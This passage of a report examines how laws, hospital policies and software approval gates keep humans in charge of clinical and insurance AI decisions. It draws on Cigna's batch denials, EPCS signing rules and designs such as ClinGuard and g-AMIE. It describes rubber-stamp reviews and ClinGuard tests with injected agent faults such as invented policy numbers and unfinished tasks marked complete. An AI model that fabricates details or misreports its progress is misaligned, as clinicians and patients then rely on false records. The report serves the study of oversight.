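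This law comes close to addressing the carboplatin case. The oncologist would have to review the AI-drafted note and dose, and her licence would still limit what she could prescribe. But the duty is to review records, and the law does not expressly require her to recalculate the dose or require the ordering software to wait until she has finished reading.

Illinois has a stricter law, but it covers only therapy. The Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, lets licensed professionals use AI for administrative and supplementary work if they keep full responsibility for it. AI may not make independent therapeutic decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. It may draft a treatment plan only if a licensed professional reviews and approves it. The state can impose penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

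"Reviews and approves" is stricter than "reviews" because the therapist has to accept the plan before using it. The ban on AI conversations matters more, because the therapist, unlike the physicians who review Doctronic's renewals, has to talk to the client herself.

### Insurers have to name who says no

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to insurers that review whether care is medically necessary, before, during or after treatment. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, to deny or modify a request on grounds of medical necessity. The reviewer must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers* explains that AI may not deny,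 delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, and that a decision may not rest solely on data about a group of patients.

The words "delay" and "determination" could cause disputes. If an insurer's software approves most requests at once and sends the rest to a doctor, who takes four days, the software has arguably delayed those requests, even though the law requires this human review. It is also unclear whether software may approve requests on its own. The ban on AI decisions mentions only denials, delays and changes, but another part of the law reserves every "determination" of medical necessity for licensed professionals, and an approval could count as one.

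Insurers must also periodically review their AI tools' results and disclose the tools' use and oversight in their written policies, according to Mondaq's *California Limits Health Plan Use of AI in Utilization Management*. The Department of Managed Health Care audits denial rates, and regulators may fine insurers for misusing AI or missing deadlines, West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025) reports. The deadlines are five business days for standard requests and 72 hours for urgent ones. A health plan that wilfully breaks the law commits a crime, according to the California Legislature. These sanctions are stronger than those most hospitals attach to their own AI policies.

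Arizona's law is more specific about who must decide, naming the insurer's medical director. An early version of the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) explicitly barred insurers from using AI to deny claims. The Legislature's official summary of the signed law does not mention AI. It says instead that, from 1 July 2026, the medical director must individually review each denial for medical necessity, using independent medical judgement and not relying solely on recommendations from any other source.

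The final wording is probably better because an insurer can't avoid it by arguing that its software is a simple set of rules and not AI, and because it also covers a medical director who copies the opinion of a nurse or an outside contractor. The Arizona Medical Association's *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) says the law stops insurers from using AI as the final decision-maker. That is a fair description of its effect, but AI may still prepare the recommendation that the director reads. According to the Arizona House of Representatives, an existing rule requires the medical director who refused a treatment to sign the written denial, so the patient can learn who made the decision.

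The California Medical Association co-sponsored SB 1120, and the Arizona Medical Association introduced its state's bill. Doctors' support may partly explain why the rules for insurers are so definite. A profession can more easily demand a named decision-maker at an insurance company than accept a new legal duty in its own clinics. A denial is also easier to regulate than a treatment, because it produces a dated letter and the patient can appeal it.

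State insurance laws generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills directly, or to coverage decisions under Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare benefits, mostly to people over 65. Federal rules govern those decisions instead. Before a Medicare Advantage plan refuses care as medically unnecessary, a physician or another suitable professional with expertise in the relevant field must review the decision. If the patient appeals, someone who took no part in the first decision must review it.

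The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs Medicare, explained in February 2024 how these rules apply to algorithms. Software may help with a coverage decision, but the plan must consider the individual patient. For example, the plan may not end payment for nursing care based only on a predicted length of stay.

In January 2026 the agency began a six-state pilot called WISeR, in which technology companies use AI to help review requests for selected treatments under traditional Medicare. A licensed clinician must make any decision against payment, but the rule does little to make that clinician independent. The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, so they benefit when their own clinicians refuse requests.

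| Law or guidance | Decision covered | Who must decide | What that person must do | Must software enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Use of a high-risk system | Nobody specific | Be able to understand, override and stop the system | In part: the design must make oversight possible, but needs no approval gate |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Use of a high-risk system | Nobody specific, but the deployer must assign overseers | Oversee the system | No |
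| FDA guidance | Use of exempt software by health professionals | The professional, using her own judgement | Nothing specific, but she must be able to review the basis | No, though the software or its labelling must explain the basis |
| Texas SB 1188 | Diagnosis and treatment recommendations | The licensed practitioner | Review AI-created records and tell the patient | No |
| Illinois therapy law | Therapy plans and recommendations | A licensed professional | Review and approve them | No |
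| California SB 1120 | Insurers' denials and changes | A licensed physician or other competent professional | Consider the request and the patient's own circumstances | No |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Insurers' denials | The insurer's medical director | Review each case individually and use independent judgement | No |
| Medicare Advantage rules | Insurers' denials | A physician or other professional with relevant expertise | Review the decision before the plan issues it | No |

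None of these rules requires an approval gate. By contrast, U.S. rules on electronic prescriptions for controlled drugs require the software to verify the prescriber's identity in two ways before she can sign.

### How long is a review?

An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that the state required a licensed reviewer well before it regulated AI. The problem was how reviewers carried out their reviews. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used a program called PxDx to help deny more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or roughly 100 hours in total. Cigna disputed the account and described the program as a simple tool that speeds up payment for routine procedures.

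SB 1120 would make such a process harder to defend, since nobody can consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds. It is less clear whether a doctor would comply by spending 40 seconds reading a summary written by the same software that recommended the denial. The word "individually" in Arizona's law should rule out signing denials in batches. But its ban on relying "solely" on a recommendation is easy to meet, because a director who reads the AI's recommendation and one line of the patient's record has arguably relied on two sources. None of the laws in the table sets a minimum review time or specifies which documents the reviewer must open.

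A fixed minimum review time would be a crude remedy, because an experienced pharmacist may need only ten seconds to see that a GFR of 90 is out of date, while a tired doctor can miss it after three minutes. Audit logs could still expose the worst cases, such as a reviewer who never opened the patient's record or who signed 60 denials in a minute.

Patients have sued over who makes coverage decisions, mostly by relying on what insurers had promised them. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, families allege that UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict to cut off payment for nursing care against doctors' advice. The program estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because Medicare law overrode them, but let the contract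 claims continue. UnitedHealth's own documents had said that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions, and the court could examine whether they did.

*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, a case over PxDx, raises a similar issue because members argue that a medical director was supposed to decide whether their care was necessary. A federal judge in California let part of the case proceed in March 2025. Both rulings came at an early stage, so neither established what the reviewers did or how much review would have been enough. Both cases concern conduct from before SB 1120 and the Arizona law took effect.

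The UnitedHealth ruling gives some legal force to a written promise about who decides. But an insurer worried about claims based on that promise could remove it from its next policy document, which it can't do with a requirement set by statute.

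## Human oversight by policy

An insurer or hospital can comply with most of these laws by instructing its staff to review what the AI produces. Under this approach, called oversight by policy, a written rule requires someone to check the output, but the software doesn't confirm that anyone has. For the carboplatin tool, the rule could be one sentence requiring the responsible oncologist to compare each drafted dose with the patient's latest kidney result before she signs. The hospital can back up the rule with training, a signed statement that she did the check, spot checks of her work, and discipline if she ignores the rule.

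### What the rule asks of staff

Liu and Liu want such a rule to specify who reviews, when, with what information and power to override, and how the reviewer documents the review. Official guidance can be much less specific. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI clinical use guide* (2025) tells clinicians to educate themselves on how AI tools operate and to comply with their organisation's governance. That is reasonable national advice, but a hospital that copied it would not have told the oncologist what to check.

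Even a precise rule takes time to follow. If the comparison takes three minutes and the oncologist has 40 drafts, the hospital has given her two hours of work. The hospital can give her the authority to challenge a draft by putting that authority in writing. Duke Health's *Comment*, which summarises a paper by Davy van de Sande and two colleagues, also lists knowledge of the system, time and a practical ability to intervene as conditions for effective oversight, and the hospital has to spend money to provide all three.

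Training is meant to give staff the knowledge they need to oversee a tool. At NYU Langone Health, staff run a new tool in the background for months and then show its alerts to a small group of physician leaders, according to TechTarget's *6 clinician training strategies for AI clinical decision support*. The hospital can then base its training on how the tool behaved during this trial. But staff learn about the tool as it was then, so an update that makes it accept month-old blood tests would leave their training out of date. Doctors also learn to oversee a task partly by doing it, so trainees who leave the task to software may later be worse at noticing the software's mistakes, according to Morgan, Hashem and colleagues (2023) in *'Team-in-the-loop'*.

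The signed statement is called an attestation. It can be as little as a tick box above the signature, which the oncologist can tick in a second without looking at the kidney result. *Beyond Automation* argues that regulators should not assign responsibility simply by placing a human signature at the end of an algorithmic process.

Attestation also works only if people are willing to withhold it. Morgan and colleagues describe how hierarchy in clinical teams can stop junior staff from sharing opinions, and even facts, that a senior colleague needs. A newly qualified pharmacist who sees that a consultant has already signed for 575 mg needs some courage to hold the dose.

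In a spot check, someone re-examines a sample of finished decisions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 conversations with an AI coach between therapy sessions, explains why a service might sample. Clinicians who must review every message get tired and make errors, while ad hoc review is likely to miss important kinds of failure. The paper advises professionals to ask how often people review conversations, how they choose which ones to review and what happens when they find a problem.

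Small random samples miss most rare errors, as Utah's monthly samples would. A pharmacist who re-checks signed doses should therefore add to the random sample cases in which the patient's GFR had recently changed. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) similarly recommends that, when one AI system screens another's output, clinicians review both random and high-risk cases, including outputs that the screening system rejected. The pharmacist should likewise review drafts the oncologist changed, because the oncologist can be wrong to overrule the software.

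Professional regulators can discipline doctors after a complaint, and hospitals can add their own sanctions, but both must first learn that a doctor skipped a review. Without good records, managers will mostly find out after a patient has been harmed. Punishing the oncologist is also hard to defend if the hospital gave her half an hour to review 40 drafts.

### Cigna's batch denials

The best-documented example of a required review that apparently did not happen comes from health insurance. Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system began as a list of tests and treatments that the company accepted for particular illnesses. If a claim didn't match the list, the software flagged it for denial and sent it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect medical directors to examine patient records and use their expertise. Former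 Cigna doctors said they signed the denials in batches without opening the files, and one said that 50 took about ten seconds.

This helps explain how they averaged 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 denials. According to internal records, one medical director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Spending one minute on each would have taken about 2,000 hours, or the full working time of six doctors over those two months. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, said reviewing each denial manually would have meant hiring many more medical directors.

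The savings came from claims that had been too small to dispute. A normal denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay the claim. When it considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it estimated it would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million. Medical directors received a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

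Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, did appeal when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the blood test, an outside reviewer read his records and found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

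Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and later, in Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, disputed its accuracy. The company told ProPublica it was incorrect to say that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said that reviews take place after treatment and so do not deny anyone care. That is true of the test already done, but a $350 bill may make a patient hesitate to have another. Cigna declined to answer detailed questions about the numbers, and its account is hard to reconcile with that of Muney, who said that neither a doctor nor a nurse reviewed these claims.

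Cigna said in a statement, reported in InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, that PxDx uses neither AI nor an algorithm. Cigna (2025) repeated in court that PxDx is not an "algorithm". The label matters little for oversight because, if the former employees are right, the doctors were not reviewing claims, and a more sophisticated program would only have added to what they had to check.

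The California lawsuit, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, has narrowed considerably. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the federal court found no genuine dispute that the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, had never gone through PxDx. A Cigna medical officer had testified that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and those three had none. The court also dismissed all the plaintiffs' direct claims for unpaid benefits. It let the claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition continue because Cigna's own rules required a human doctor to evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025).

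By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained. The parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) reports that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties proposed giving the plaintiffs until 29 October to ask the court to let them represent a wider class of patients, with the last brief on that question due in March 2027. The schedule then in force set the trial for 30 November 2027. A parallel case in Connecticut, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*, shares witnesses with this one.

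### Whether hospital staff do the reviews

Cigna saved money when its doctors worked quickly, but a hospital gains much less from leaving a chemotherapy dose unchecked, so the Cigna figures can't be used to estimate how often hospital staff skip reviews. The closest measurement for hospitals comes from Westbrook and colleagues, who found that nurses performed most of the required double-checks but almost none independently, though that study didn't involve AI.

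*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. In response, the researchers produced a six-point checklist covering design through maintenance.

Yesil's article names neither the review nor its authors, and does not explain how they chose the 12 studies or what they counted as a formal mechanism. Its headline also overstates the finding, because a paper about a model's accuracy could easily leave out a pharmacist's weekly check of the tool's output. Even if the 12 studies were a random sample, finding no mechanism in any of them would be compatible with about 22% of all such studies reporting one. The result is decent evidence that researchers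 seldom write about continuing oversight, as El Arab and colleagues found for accountability in nursing, but weak evidence that hospitals lack it.

Other papers support the same conclusion but do not prove it. *From Algorithm to Bedside* states that most deployed clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated and that hospitals rarely have funding to do so. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, concludes that researchers should now spend less time arguing that monitoring is desirable and more time producing evidence on how to do it, including how to measure over-reliance on AI.

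### The case for a written rule

Hospitals still have sensible reasons to use written rules, which can cover cases that nobody foresaw. For example, if a patient has lost a lot of muscle during his illness, a common blood test will make his kidneys look healthier than they are, even if the result is from this morning. Software that checks only the date would pass the dose, but a rule that tells the oncologist to make sure the GFR is right for this patient covers the problem. *News and views*, an article for dentists, gives the usual argument for human sign-off, that people contribute professional judgement, context and accountability. Morgan and colleagues add that senior clinicians often oversee juniors by questioning them about their reasoning, which would be hard to reduce to a list of conditions.

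A rule is also quick to change. If pharmacists discover that the tool is using old blood tests, their manager can tell everyone that same day to check the test dates, while a software fix could take the vendor weeks.

Rules can also allow for emergencies. A doctor treating sepsis can give the antibiotic first and document her review of the AI's suggestion afterwards. But a tired doctor with a long queue can come to use this exception routinely. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* suggests matching oversight to clinical risk: an audit afterwards may be enough for administrative tasks, while diagnosis and treatment need stronger control beforehand. A policy can draw that distinction task by task.

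### The case against, and some replies

Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2025) that physicians are poorly prepared for the share of AI governance that regulators and hospitals leave to them, and that most clinicians lack the expertise or time to evaluate AI. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) recounts one of his examples, an algorithm that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where researchers developed it but failed elsewhere. It had learned to recognise features of the original hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease. A doctor looking at one X-ray at a time would have had little chance of noticing this, and clinicians often miss such flaws even with tools meant to reveal them.

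Price also points out that the expert may not be available. In an interview with the University of Michigan Law School, he gives the example of a tool that does an ophthalmologist's work. If an ophthalmologist must check every result, the tool is of little use in a town without one.

He accepts that clinicians will remain involved for a long time and wants hospitals to define each clinician's role. Explaining a result kindly to a patient is a different job from checking its accuracy. In the long run, he wants developers to test AI with minimal clinician oversight and experts to audit random samples after release.

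This objection can be partly answered. Price expects clinicians' knowledge of AI to improve as medical schools teach it, although he thinks automation bias will persist. A hospital also doesn't have to rely on one clinician, since a pharmacist and a nurse may see the same order. But extra people help only if they check the same thing, and just one of ASCO's four chemotherapy verifications covers the dose calculation. Price's alternative, auditing random samples, can reveal that a tool is getting worse, but usually too late to help a patient like the one who received 575 mg.

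*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., The BMJ, 2026) argues that clinician review shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. In its example, an endocrinologist recognizes a thyroid cyst as harmless on ultrasound, but the AI flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Rejecting it means extra documentation, a worried patient to reassure and possible liability if the AI turns out to be right. A written right to reject the AI's recommendation does little to change these incentives.

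A hospital could make the paperwork more equal by asking doctors for the same short explanation whether they accept or reject the AI's advice. The model policy in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability* would have clinicians document both reliance and overrides but give a reason only for overrides, so agreeing would still be easier.

In a *Lancet* viewpoint of 6 June 2026, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues describe human review as more "symbolic reassurance" than protection, according to a summary by Pakenham-Walsh (2026). They argue that clinicians lack the conditions to question AI properly, that AI can widen existing inequalities, and that a single reviewer may miss harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups. They propose treating AI output as one contribution to a clinical discussion, giving communities authority to suspend harmful systems, and moving liability towards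 the organisations that design and deploy them.

A better review rule can't easily address their point about inequality, because an oncologist who approves one dose at a time can't see that the tool errs more often for one group of patients. To detect that, the hospital has to compare results across groups. They also note that continuous review is unrealistic in many poorer countries, where clinicians see very large numbers of patients. That is a good reason not to pretend that review happens, but a clinic there would still need separate evidence that unsupervised AI is safe.

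*How AI can Learn from the Law* (Cohen, Babic and Gerke, 2023) proposes another option, which is to bring in human experts only on appeal. This would reserve their limited time for disputed decisions, but Cigna's estimate that 5% of patients would appeal suggests that many wrong decisions could stand. Review on appeal also suits insurance much better than chemotherapy, because an appeal can recover $350 but can't undo a dose already given.

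The *JAMA* argument that AI will do better without doctors has some experimental support. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that AI alone can outperform people using the same AI on complex medical reasoning tasks. It adds that the studies showing this do not reflect the breadth of clinical practice, and that many participants had never used advanced generative AI. Trials of mandatory review provide more direct evidence.

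### Making the rule checkable

A hospital can check whether staff follow its rule by having the ordering software log each review and add up how many drafts each oncologist signs in a month and how long she has them open. Cigna already counted each medical director's cases every month, so it could have seen from those counts that the directors had no time to read the files.

Disagreement rates are also easy to collect, and *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* includes override rates among the things hospitals should monitor. But they are hard to interpret alone. *The Medical AI Safety Checklist Clinicians Need*, a post on the physician's blog CED Clinic, points out that a high rate could mean the tool is poor or users distrust good advice, while a low rate could mean the tool is excellent or users accept whatever it produces.

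Sampled re-review can distinguish between these explanations. Suppose the tool drafts 500 doses and oncologists change five of them, a disagreement rate of 1%. A pharmacist then randomly selects 99 of the 495 accepted drafts and calculates each dose from the patient's record before looking at the AI's figure. If she finds four that the oncologist should have changed, about 20 of the accepted drafts were probably wrong, and the oncologists caught only about five of 25 errors. The estimate of 20 rests on only four errors, so the true number could easily be half or twice as large. Even so, the hospital would know that its 1% disagreement rate did not mean the tool was excellent.

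The policy should state in advance how the hospital will respond to missed errors. For example, two in a month could lead to a review of the tool and of the oncologists' workload. Research has not yet established a standard threshold, so the hospital would have to choose one and adjust it.

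## Human oversight built into the software

A pharmacist who re-checks accepted drafts finds most of the wrong doses after patients have received them. Technical enforcement acts earlier because the software blocks a proposed action until an authorised person approves it. The hospital still needs written rules about who may decide, but a busy oncologist can no longer skip the approval.

### The 575 mg draft at the gate

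Suppose the hospital builds an approval gate into its ordering system. The dosing tool gets its own account, which can read laboratory results and write drafts but can't sign anything. The tool drafts an order for 575 mg, as before. If a fault or a bad update causes the tool to send the order straight to the pharmacy, the ordering system blocks it.

The oncologist opens the draft and presses "sign". The system confirms her identity, for example with her password and a code from a device she carries. It then checks that she has the right role and chemotherapy privilege, and that she is either the oncologist responsible for this patient or the one on call. A resident who tried to sign would get an error message. Because carboplatin is a high-risk drug, the system also requires an oncology pharmacist to sign from her own account. The order reaches the pharmacy only after both have signed. If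 the pharmacist wants 375 mg, she sends the draft back, and any change of dose cancels the oncologist's signature.

The gate guarantees that no order goes to the pharmacy without an authenticated approval from an authorised person. An approval is authenticated if it came with that person's credentials, and the person is authorised if the system's role list allowed them to approve that kind of order at that moment. The guarantee depends on an accurate role list and covers only actions that have to pass through the gate.

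Requiring both signatures does not guarantee that anyone thought about the dose. The oncologist and the pharmacist could both sign for 575 mg within seconds, without noticing the age of the blood test, and the software would have worked as designed. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a guide for academic medical centres, points out that a person who approves an AI-generated order in under five seconds is technically in the loop but isn't exercising oversight. Cigna's doctors would also have passed such a gate, since by their own account they signed the denials. The pharmacist's signature also adds little if she starts from the oncologist's figure, as nurses often start from a colleague's figure when they double-check.

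### Drafts, permissions and stops

Most of these controls predate clinical AI. In many hospitals, a medical student can prepare an order that stays inactive until a doctor co-signs it, and the same mechanism can hold an AI system's draft orders.

Commercial tools already work this way. Oracle's agent fills in its drafts partly from the patient's earlier orders, the physician's list of favourites and the organisation's preferences. Microsoft's *Manage orders in DAX Copilot for Epic* describes a more limited tool, which can't create orders in its own "Orders" tab. If the hospital enables the feature, the tool sends its suggestions to the record system, which matches them to available orders "for quick placement". Both products leave approval to the clinician but make it fast, and she has little reason to check a draft closely if it looks like her usual order.

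Role-based permissions determine what each account may do, and hospitals can extend them to AI agents. The matrix in *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* lets an agent read records within a limited scope without human approval. A clinician must attest to any message the agent drafts for a patient and separately approve every order and change to the medication list. For requests to insurers, the matrix requires only periodic review by the institution and makes human review of low-risk requests optional. That seems lenient because, according to the same guide, an error in such a request reaches an outside system before anyone looks at it.

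The oncologist can't dismiss a hard stop like an ordinary warning, so it could catch the old blood test that a signature alone would have missed. The hospital could block any carboplatin order whose GFR comes from a test more than seven days old or differs by 20% or more from a newer result. A hard stop can also delay needed treatment, a risk that researchers have studied in trials.

Emergency access lets a clinician bypass some of these controls. She states a reason and acts without the usual permission, and someone reviews the case later. Like the emergency exception in a written policy, this access can become routine unless someone reads the reasons. The AI tool's account should have no emergency access.

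### Two-factor signing for controlled drugs

In the United States, federal rules specify in detail how a prescriber must approve electronic prescriptions for controlled drugs, such as opioids. Under eCFR's *Electronic Prescriptions* (2010), from the online edition of the federal regulations, a prescriber's "agent" may enter the details, but only the prescriber registered with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) may sign. She must use two of three factors: something she knows, such as a password; a physical trait, such as a fingerprint; and a device separate from the computer. DEA's *Electronic Prescriptions for Controlled Substances (EPCS) Q&A* (2023) limits signing credentials to people who have passed an identity check. An AI system could not sign a prescription, but it could perhaps enter the details as an agent does, although the rule predates such systems.

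While the prescriber signs, the screen must show the patient's name, the drug, its strength, the quantity, the directions and a statement that she is legally signing the prescription. If anyone changes these details after she has marked the prescription as ready, she must review it again. Any change after she has signed cancels the prescription. She may sign several prescriptions at once only if they are for the same patient and she has marked each one as ready.

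The required screen omits the patient's kidney function, other medicines and diagnosis. A signature is therefore only weak evidence that the drug suited the patient, though it is strong evidence of who signed for which drug.

The rule also controls who may change the list of authorised signers. In a hospital, one office checks each prescriber's identity and licence and draws up the list, which two people must approve. In a separate office, one person then enters the permissions into the software and a second activates them. A dishonest or careless administrator therefore can't add a new prescriber alone. A prescription is invalid if any of the required functions was disabled when the prescriber signed it.

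Carboplatin is not a controlled drug, so none of this applies to the 575 mg order. A hospital could still copy much of it at modest cost, because oncologists often prescribe opioids for cancer pain and many will already have the credentials.

### Gates for AI agents

A standard ordering system handles one draft and one signature at a time. An AI agent may prepare a referral, send it, wait for a reply and then book transport, so a hospital has to decide which of these steps need approval. Several designs from 2026 enforce that decision with a separate layer of software between the agent and the record system.

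*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes such a layer from Duke University. The AI agent proposes an action, and a rule-based checker approves it, returns it for correction, or blocks it and passes it to a person. The institution writes the rules, sets the thresholds and names an owner for each workflow. High-risk clinical orders stay as drafts until an authorised clinician signs them. Only defined, low-risk administrative tasks may eventually go ahead without a person's approval, and the software automatically requires approval again if, for example, near misses increase.

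The team has tested ClinGuard on synthetic patients and past hospital records, but not in live care. The main example is placing a patient in a skilled nursing facility. The researchers added faults to the agent's proposals, such as an invented policy number or an unfinished task marked as complete. The checker caught 91.1% of 1,000 faulty proposals for synthetic patients and 87.4% of 500 based on real records. Nearly all the misses among the synthetic patients involved missing documents. The original proposals lacked those documents too, so the test could not always show that the checker had reacted to the added fault.

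A more important limitation is that no proposal in these tests reached approval, partly because the records lacked required forms. The tests therefore show that the checker can block bad proposals, but not that it lets good ones through. The checks took less than 1% of the processing time. Duke's researchers have not yet built the connection ClinGuard needs to write to a commercial record system, which depends on the vendor's permission. They plan a trial in which hospital units adopt ClinGuard at randomly chosen times. Three of the researchers are inventors on a patent application that covers it.

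One of the test faults was a proposal based on an outdated copy of the patient's record. The carboplatin error was similar, but a check for outdated records might not catch it. If the record is current and the dosing tool uses the older of two blood tests, the hospital would need a specific rule about test dates.

The Clinical Harness gives clinicians a more explicit choice. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the system with nine AI functions for osteoporosis, from reading scans to planning surgery. The institution registers each function with its intended patients, contraindications and version, and the software blocks any use outside those limits. After the functions estimate a patient's fracture risk and propose a treatment, a clinician confirms, changes or rejects the proposal. If two functions disagree, the software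 flags the conflict for reconciliation or review instead of averaging the answers.

The Harness is a specification, and its designers do not claim its nine functions already work together. They propose validating each function separately, running the whole system silently alongside normal care, and then studying it with clinicians still in charge. Success at one stage would not automatically permit the next. The institution would have to set the criteria in advance and name the people responsible.

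*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes that an AI agent collect signed statements from independent sources before it may prescribe. In the paper's example, the patient's record system, a drug-interaction service and a DEA licence service each confirm a fact. Each statement applies to one request and soon expires. The agent submits the statements, which it cannot forge, to a central program that checks the signatures, applies the institution's policy and refuses the request unless every condition holds.

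This design lets the institution decide what evidence a prescription needs. The example policy checks that a clinician's licence is valid but does not require the clinician to approve the prescription. That would not satisfy the federal signing rule for controlled drugs. A hospital could fix this by making the prescriber's approval another required statement.

The signatures also cannot show that a statement is true, as Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges. A laboratory system could correctly sign a statement today that the patient's latest available GFR is 90, even if the test is three weeks old. Checking the date of the statement would not reveal this, so the policy has to ask for the date of the test. The design has been built as proof-of-concept software but has not been tested clinically.

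### Google's guardrailed AMIE

Google has tested an approval gate with physicians and actors. Its Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) is a language-model system that interviews patients by text chat. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) evaluates guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), a version that withholds individual diagnoses and treatment advice until a physician approves them.

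During the chat, a second AI component checks each reply for individual medical advice and can rewrite it before the patient sees it. When g-AMIE has enough information, it writes a clinical note and drafts a message to the patient with a likely diagnosis and next steps. The physician sees both beside the full transcript, on a screen that Google designed with the help of 10 outpatient physicians. She can edit them, then send the message or request a follow-up consultation. She doesn't have to be online during the chat, so she could review cases between appointments.

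The researchers used 60 invented cases. Actors played the patient in each case three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The comparison groups had 20 physicians, 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants. Like g-AMIE, these clinicians had to withhold advice and write a note and a message. Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed the results without knowing who had conducted the interview. Nineteen more physicians then judged the quality of the whole process.

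| Share of cases | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld individual advice during the chat | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewing physician accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Favourable rating for overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

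These figures are poor evidence that g-AMIE is better than clinicians in ordinary practice. The clinicians had no training in this unusual task, and physicians in particular are used to discussing a diagnosis while they take a history. Vedadi and colleagues also caution that actors and text chats don't reproduce a real clinic. The study suggests the workflow could save time. Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation in an earlier study. It took slightly longer than reviewing a case from the human groups, probably because g-AMIE wrote longer notes.

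The physicians' approval did not reliably improve the result. Their edits made g-AMIE's diagnoses better in about four of the 60 cases and worse in 13. The edits consistently corrected invented details and tended to improve the follow-up plans, but the independent evaluators judged that the physicians had not edited the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of the g-AMIE cases. Some of these disagreements may reflect different ideas of a good note, and the reviewing physicians could not ask the patient questions directly. A hospital with this approval step could truthfully say that a physician had approved every message, even if many of the edits were poor.

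g-AMIE's two safeguards also differ in strength. The diagnosis goes to the patient only if a physician sends it, which is a real gate. The filter on the chat is another language model, and it can miss things. Evaluators found possible individual advice in 10% of the chats, though none that they considered definite. In one, g-AMIE suggested that a patient keep a more detailed record of blood pressure readings. People do not always agree on what counts as advice either. When three raters examined 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE chats, they agreed on 80%.

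A later study tested AMIE in a real clinic without this gate. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 patients who chatted with AMIE before urgent care appointments in Boston. AMIE told patients about possible diagnoses before they saw their own clinician. A physician watched every chat through a shared screen and could stop it for reasons such as potential harm. Afterwards, the physician discussed the chat with the patient and corrected any errors.

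None of the supervising physicians had to stop a chat, but with only 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Live supervision also occupies a physician for the whole conversation, which g-AMIE's delayed approval should avoid. The Boston results therefore can't show how well g-AMIE's gate would work with real patients.

### What an audit log entry should contain

An approval gate produces a record each time someone uses it. Under the controlled-drug rule in the eCFR, each audit record must include the time, the type of event, the person who acted and whether the action succeeded. Such a record could prove that the oncologist signed for 575 mg at 14:10, but not what she knew about the patient's kidneys.

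The newer designs would record more. Wu and colleagues' design keeps a copy of the information the system had at the time, the versions of the rules it applied and the options it rejected. Xu and colleagues' design would also log the clinician's response. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Decision2Care, a system that stores the probability of every option at each step. A reviewer can remove a test result and run the case again. In records from 546 past emergency admissions, removing two pancreas tests cut the system's accuracy for pancreatitis by 54 percentage points.

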